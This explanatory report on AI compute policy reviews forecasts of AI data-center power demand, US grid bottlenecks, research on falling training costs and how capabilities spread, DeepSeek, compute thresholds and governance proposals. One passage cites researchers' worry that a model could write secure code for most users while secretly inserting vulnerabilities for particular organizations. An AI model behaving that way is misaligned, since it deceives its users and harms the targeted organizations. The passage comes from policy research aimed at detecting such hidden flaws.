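| RAND, January 2025 | Chip supply keeps growing exponentially | 327 GW |
| EPRI | Total AI capacity grows 70% a year | 140 GW |
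| EPRI | Installed NVIDIA chips keep increasing at the recent rate | 120 GW |
| EPRI | Big technology companies' AI spending grows 40% a year | 100 GW |
| EPRI | The same spending grows 5% a year | 60 GW |
| *AI climate trajectories* | Companies carry out their disclosed plans | 48.5 GW |

EPRI's highest figure is less than half the RAND team's, although both use a 70% growth rate. EPRI applied the rate to total capacity for five years. The RAND figures imply that capacity almost doubled in 2025, and they appear to include one more year of growth.

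RAND's first-year forecast, which implied about 21 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025, has held up fairly well. w.media's *Measuring AI’s power appetite ‘bottom-up’* reports an estimate of as much as 23 GW, based on chip production. Epoch AI's chip count points to a similar level. The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, which would need about 30 GW at the H100's efficiency and about 19 GW at that of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips.

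The evidence on growth since then is mixed. The computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold a year and their efficiency improves 1.4-fold, so the electrical power they need grows about 1.8-fold a year, slightly faster than the RAND team assumed. But electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose by only 50% in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026).

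The projection of 327 GW for 2030 is much harder to defend. At 70% average use, that capacity would consume about 2,000 terawatt-hours a year, while the IEA expects all data centers to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. The total for disclosed plans is probably too low, because companies haven't announced everything they'll build by 2030 and some AI chips are in ordinary data centers. Still, that total is below what the RAND team expected by 2027.

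Pilz's earlier work also casts doubt on the higher number. In 2023 he and Heim thought the industry could hardly grow by more than 40% a year. Under the RAND forecast, world capacity would grow by 39% a year, from about 156 GW in 2027 to 415 GW in 2030, even if the 88 GW of other data centers didn't grow at all.

### Why forecasts of electricity demand overshoot

Forecasters have overestimated data centers' electricity use before. Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025) respond to reports of "explosive" growth with measured data in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, a guide funded by NVIDIA. Data centers' electricity use rose by about 56% between 2005 and 2010 but only slightly in the years after that, because operators had learned to run several workloads on each server and waste less power on cooling. People extending the earlier trend had not expected these improvements.

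The same thing could happen with AI, but some of those savings are no longer available, because AI data centers already lose little power to cooling. Pilz's growth rates also already include the steady improvement in chips. Better efficiency may not reduce demand. EPRI notes that developers who switch to less precise number formats, which need less power per operation, could train with more operations.

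Falling investment is a more serious threat to the trend. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that all their extrapolations depend on AI earning enough to justify the spending. In EPRI's forecasts, slower spending growth alone reduces AI capacity in 2030 from 100 GW to 60 GW.

Another objection, from a London Economics International (2025) analysis for the Southern Environmental Law Center, is that the data center growth projected for the United States would require 90% of the world's chip supply through 2030, which the consultants called unrealistic, as CIO Dive reported. This is a strong argument against adding up American utilities' forecasts. It is weaker against the RAND forecast, which starts from chip supply, though that forecast still depends on chip makers expanding as quickly as it assumes.

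Overestimating demand leaves utilities' customers paying for unneeded power plants, and underestimating it raises the risk of blackouts, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) explains. This is a reason for planners to use the range of forecasts rather than the 327 GW figure alone.

### Can the United States supply the power?

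Pilz and his RAND co-authors were mainly concerned about delays in the United States. In parts of the country such as Virginia, a new site could wait four to seven years for a grid connection, according to TweakTown's report on the findings. New transmission lines need permits from several states and often face local opposition. Data centers need their own permits, particularly for backup generators, and companies' environmental commitments rule out some of the power that is easiest to get. The RAND team warned that if these problems persist, American companies may build abroad, where the United States has less oversight and the risk of theft is greater.

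They called for more research into the bottlenecks and suggested simpler permitting for power plants, transmission lines and data centers. More efficient chips could also reduce the need for power. Two months later, Mahmood, Byrd and three colleagues, including Pilz, submitted *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production* (2025) to the federal government, which was preparing an AI action plan. The paper proposed ways to expand energy capacity.

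Builders have since avoided some of the delays by generating their own electricity. According to Epoch AI, at least three of Stargate's seven sites will use on-site gas plants so they don't have to wait for a grid connection.

American developers plan to add 300 GW of generating capacity by 2030, about half of it on customers' own sites, TechRepublic reports. After allowing for canceled projects, retiring plants and unreliable output, RAND researchers expect a net gain of 82 GW. That would cover the growth of about 45 GW that EPRI forecasts in American AI capacity, although other users need power too. It would not cover the 327 GW forecast even if the United States hosted only half of that capacity, because American AI data centers would then need about 160 GW.

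Location makes the shortage worse. Most of the planned grid capacity is in Texas, and some other regions may lose more capacity than they gain. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) assessed 22 possible locations for very large data centers and found only moderate potential at most of them. Two of the three best were in Texas.

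Reforms could add another 92 to 297 GW of power by 2030, according to RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026). The largest gain, 65 to 130 GW, would come from faster grid connections and better use of existing ones. Faster permitting would add 16 to 54 GW, and backup and on-site generators 11 to 106 GW. The total is the sum of the separate estimates, even though the researchers stress that the reforms depend on one another. For example, a power plant that gets its permit sooner adds no power if it then waits years for a grid connection.

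## What cheaper training implies for governing AI through compute

The cost of the largest AI supercomputers nearly doubles each year, but the cost of training a model to a given level of performance keeps falling. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) examine how this affects who can build dangerous models and when. They published a shorter version under the same title at AAAI, a large AI conference (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025). The argument is theoretical, and its graphs aren't meant to show how steep the real curves are.

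### The access effect and the performance effect

The model gets from money to performance in two steps. A developer invests *i* dollars in training compute, which buys *b* operations. The operations then produce a model with performance *p*, a directly measurable quantity such as a language model's error in predicting text:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is the price performance of hardware and f_a is the efficiency of algorithms. Pilz and colleagues call the combination compute efficiency. Both functions improve over time as chips deliver more operations per dollar and algorithms achieve more with each operation.

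When training gets cheaper, a developer can train better models on the same budget, which is the performance effect. Reaching a given level of performance also takes less money, so more developers can afford it, which is the access effect. On a graph of performance against investment, both effects describe the same shift of the curve, which can be read as upward or to the left. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) had already defined both effects for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*. Pilz and his co-authors say they drew heavily on that paper and applied its ideas to compute.

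They distinguish performance from capabilities, which are the real tasks a model can do. A capability may appear abruptly even though performance improves smoothly. They imagine a "Capability X" that a model gains once its performance passes some level, and consider how it reaches three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend enough to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies adding AI tools to their products, spend significant sums without trying to lead. Compute-limited actors include academics and individuals.

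At first, nobody can train a model with Capability X. As efficiency improves, a large compute investor becomes able to train one, then a secondary actor, and eventually an individual. By the time the secondary actor has Capability X, the large investor may already have a more dangerous Capability Y.

If everyone has the same efficiency and more compute always helps, the biggest spender has the best model at every date. The equations establish that ranking, but they don't determine how large the lead is or how long X takes to spread. Heim and Pilz call that delay the "critical period" in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*.

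### How long the delay might last

The paper gives no length for this period, but it cites growth rates that allow a rough illustration. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Training to a fixed standard therefore became cheaper by a factor of:

2^(1/2) × 2^(12/9) ≈ 1.41 × 2.52 ≈ 3.6 a year

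A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget can afford X once its cost has fallen a hundredfold:

ln 100 ÷ ln 3.6 ≈ 3.6 years

(The two 3.6s are a coincidence.) A developer with a ten-thousandth of the budget would wait twice as long.

Two cases in the paper fit this rate fairly well. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which is a fall by a factor of 3.2 a year.

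Algorithms may now be improving faster. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, with the same hardware trend, training gets 8.5 times cheaper each year and the delay shrinks to about 2.2 years. Cutting a follower's compute by another factor of ten, for example through export controls, would add 1.8 years to the delay at the older rate and 1.1 years at the newer one.

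Actual delays have often been shorter. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) report in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that cheaper models anyone can download have in many cases matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. At the rates above, a one-year delay implies that the leader's budget is only 3.6 to 8.5 times the follower's. Developers of the cheaper models may be better funded than the illustration assumes, or may be building on work that others have released.

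### Growing budgets, secret methods and released models

In the basic model, budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from better hardware and algorithms, and nobody can use an AI model they didn't train. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions.

Leaders' budgets have grown quickly. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, more than twenty times as much as GPT-3. A leader that spends more reaches X sooner, but a smaller developer with a fixed budget still gets there on the same date, so the critical period gets longer. Suppose the leader starts with a hundred times the follower's budget and doubles it every two years, the historical rate the paper cites. After four years, its budget is 400 times the follower's. At the older rate of efficiency gains, a capability the leader discovers at that point takes 4.7 years to reach the follower.

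Secrecy can matter more than money in determining how soon a follower catches up. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. If a follower with a hundredth of the budget got no new algorithms and had to rely on cheaper chips, it would need about 13 years to catch up with X. That is an extreme case, since methods also spread through leaks, parallel discoveries and employees who change jobs. But developers guard their methods closely. When the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

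Even published algorithms may help large developers more. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a literature review and small experiments at the University of Chicago. Three improvements that work at any scale together cut the compute needed to train a small model by a factor of about 3.5. The largest historical advance, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut compute by a factor of 10 to 50, but only in large training runs. The experiments used a single small model, so the distinction between algorithms that help at any scale and those that help only at large scale rests mostly on the literature. If the distinction is right, assuming a constant rate of efficiency gains, as in the illustration above, makes small developers look closer to the frontier than they are.

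Releasing a model has the opposite effect. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and the critical period ends at once. Meta published Llama 2's parameters in July 2023. Theft has the same result for whoever steals the parameters. A developer that offers its model only through an online service can still set conditions and cut users off. Pilz's model is therefore best read as describing what happens when leading developers keep their models to themselves.

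### DeepSeek as a test case

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention by reporting that it had trained its V3 model, which matched GPT-4 on benchmarks, for only $5.6 million. In *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*, an article for Just Security, Heim and Pilz estimated that a final training run for a model of GPT-4's level should by then have cost about $3 million, given cloud prices at the time and improvements in algorithms that halve costs every eight months. By that estimate, V3 cost somewhat more than the trend predicted. DeepSeek's figure also left out staff, earlier experiments and hardware purchases, so it wasn't comparable with the hundreds of millions that American executives mentioned.

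They were less sure about R1, DeepSeek's model for step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek charged about 4% of what OpenAI charged for its comparable model, o1, which could mean that DeepSeek led in the efficiency of reasoning models.

Some commentators concluded that compute mattered less than people had thought, but Heim and Pilz argued the reverse, citing the performance effect. Companies with tens of thousands of advanced chips could apply the same savings to much larger training runs, and DeepSeek itself could have built a better model with more chips. Reasoning models also improve when they use more compute for each answer.

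Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* makes a different argument, that engineers who are short of compute are under more pressure to use it well. In Pilz's terms, scarcity lowers *b* but may speed up improvements in f_a. Both claims can be true, in which case export controls would set a rival back less than the loss of chips alone suggests. DeepSeek still depended on good hardware. University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) attributes DeepSeek's success to many incremental improvements and to advanced chips acquired through gaps and delays in the controls.

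Heim and Pilz recommended strengthening export controls, keeping Chinese open models out of critical American systems, and funding research to detect hidden flaws in models. They worried that a model could write secure code for most users but insert vulnerabilities for particular organizations. Their case for export controls concerns the models China can train next. Controls cannot restrict access to V3 and R1, which anyone can already download.

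### Do small developers catch up anyway?

Researchers at MIT doubt that a larger budget secures a lasting lead. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader with a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000 on a model. They use a published scaling law for loss, a language model's error in predicting text, where C is training compute adjusted for better algorithms:

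loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

More compute reduces the first term, but nothing reduces the 1.7. Both developers start with $1,000 and benefit from hardware that improves by a factor of 1.4 each year and algorithms that improve by a factor of 2.8. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. With these values, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it is about 0.09, even though the leader spends more than 300,000 times as much.

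Pilz and his co-authors had already conceded much of this. They note that some tasks have a ceiling on performance. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, so a better one has little value. Near a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, and smaller developers catch up. They add that quickly diminishing returns could have a similar result without a ceiling. But in trading or litigation, where the reward goes to whoever is better, even a slight advantage may be worth a great deal.

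Gundlach and his co-authors also concede that small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in ability, and that their model may not hold for AI trained by trial and error instead of on human text. Among real models, they found that the gap between the best models and those that are cheap to run had narrowed, but it looked constant or was growing when they compared models by size.

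Fogelson and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote the first MIT paper, have since narrowed the claim. They prove that developers converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score out of 100. On measures without a limit, developers converge only if the measure grows extremely slowly with compute (C), more slowly than log log C. The length of task a model can complete appears to grow much faster, so the leader would keep pulling away on this measure. Chess shows how much the choice of measure matters. Stronger engines can go on beating weaker ones, but any cheap smartphone can already defeat the human world champion.

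Recent data from a leading developer also complicates the argument from loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The MIT formula assumes smooth progress and would not have predicted this acceleration. The data covers only OpenAI's models, tested on the company's own code, and includes no small developers, so it doesn't show whether the gap has widened.

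The two sides largely agree about dangers that arise at a fixed threshold, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon. Both expect small developers to reach that capability eventually, and restrictions on compute to delay it. They disagree about whether the leading developers will still be far enough ahead to defend everyone else.

### Compute thresholds when algorithms improve quickly

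Faster algorithmic progress also weakens rules based on the size of a training run. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which was the reporting threshold in the American executive order of 2023. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

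Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research.

A tenfold reduction is about right if algorithms improve at the older rate, which halves the compute needed for a given capability every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 12 between October 2023 and June 2026. At the newer rate of sixfold a year, it falls by a factor of about 120, and a threshold that tracked the same capability would be below 10²⁴.

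Lower thresholds are harder to enforce. About 10,000 H100 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in a month at 40% of full speed. By the power estimates in Pilz's supercomputer paper, they would need about 16 MW, less than a typical new data center had in 2023. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need a tenth as many chips and 1.6 MW.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the Anthropic figures bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. A reply pointed out that the figures covered only most of Anthropic's models, so its most capable ones may have used more compute. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, others can't yet get the same results from the same compute, and the critical period depends partly on how well Anthropic keeps its methods secret.

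### What Pilz and his co-authors want governments to do

Heim and Pilz base their proposals on the order in which actors reach a dangerous capability. If a few large compute investors reach it first, governments can begin with them. Heim and Pilz suggest requiring these investors to test models for dangerous capabilities, assess the risks, report worrying results, and consider those results when deciding whether to release a model. They also want better security against theft. Compute affects both how capable a model is and how many copies of it a developer can run, so overseeing large clusters could also help governments stop a harmful model already in use.

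The 2023 paper suggests that cloud companies should check who their customers are, watch for suspicious activity and develop ways to shut down harmful models quickly. It cites the precedent of Amazon removing the social network Parler from its servers after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The conference version omits this passage. The idea has since become more relevant because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. However, checks by cloud companies would miss developers that train on their own machines.

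It would also help if companies reported their computing infrastructure, as proposed in Pilz's 2025 supercomputer paper, because a government that doesn't know who has large clusters can't tell which developers to oversee.

Oversight of the leading developers is also meant to warn everyone else about dangerous capabilities before they spread. Pilz and colleagues want developers to share what they learn about these capabilities so that governments can prepare. An advanced model could find and help fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Governments could control laboratory equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would make a model's advice on pathogens harder to use. They might have to pay for some defenses, because developers may have little reason to build them unprompted. Pilz and colleagues also want developers to give trusted researchers controlled access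 to advanced models instead of publishing the parameters, though they accept that publication makes independent scrutiny easier.

At the efficiency rates above, governments would have two to four years to do this before developers with a hundredth of the leader's budget caught up, and no time if someone released or stole the model. The authors accept that control weakens as access spreads, since regulators would have to watch a growing number of developers using less and less compute.

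Some dangerous models may never need much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. Pilz and his co-authors warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. The 2023 executive order set a special threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models, but even that was a thousand times too high to cover a model of AlphaFold's size.

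Defense may also fail where attack is easier. A very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one, and running more copies of the stronger model might not help. Other defenses have drawbacks. For example, protecting people from manipulation by AI could mean monitoring their private messages.

For capabilities too dangerous to defend against, the authors consider limits on development itself, including a joint pause by the leading developers. A pause works best while few developers can build models with these capabilities. More developers become able to build them the longer the pause lasts, so a long pause would need international coordination and strict oversight of compute. In the 2023 paper, the authors doubt that even this would give full control.
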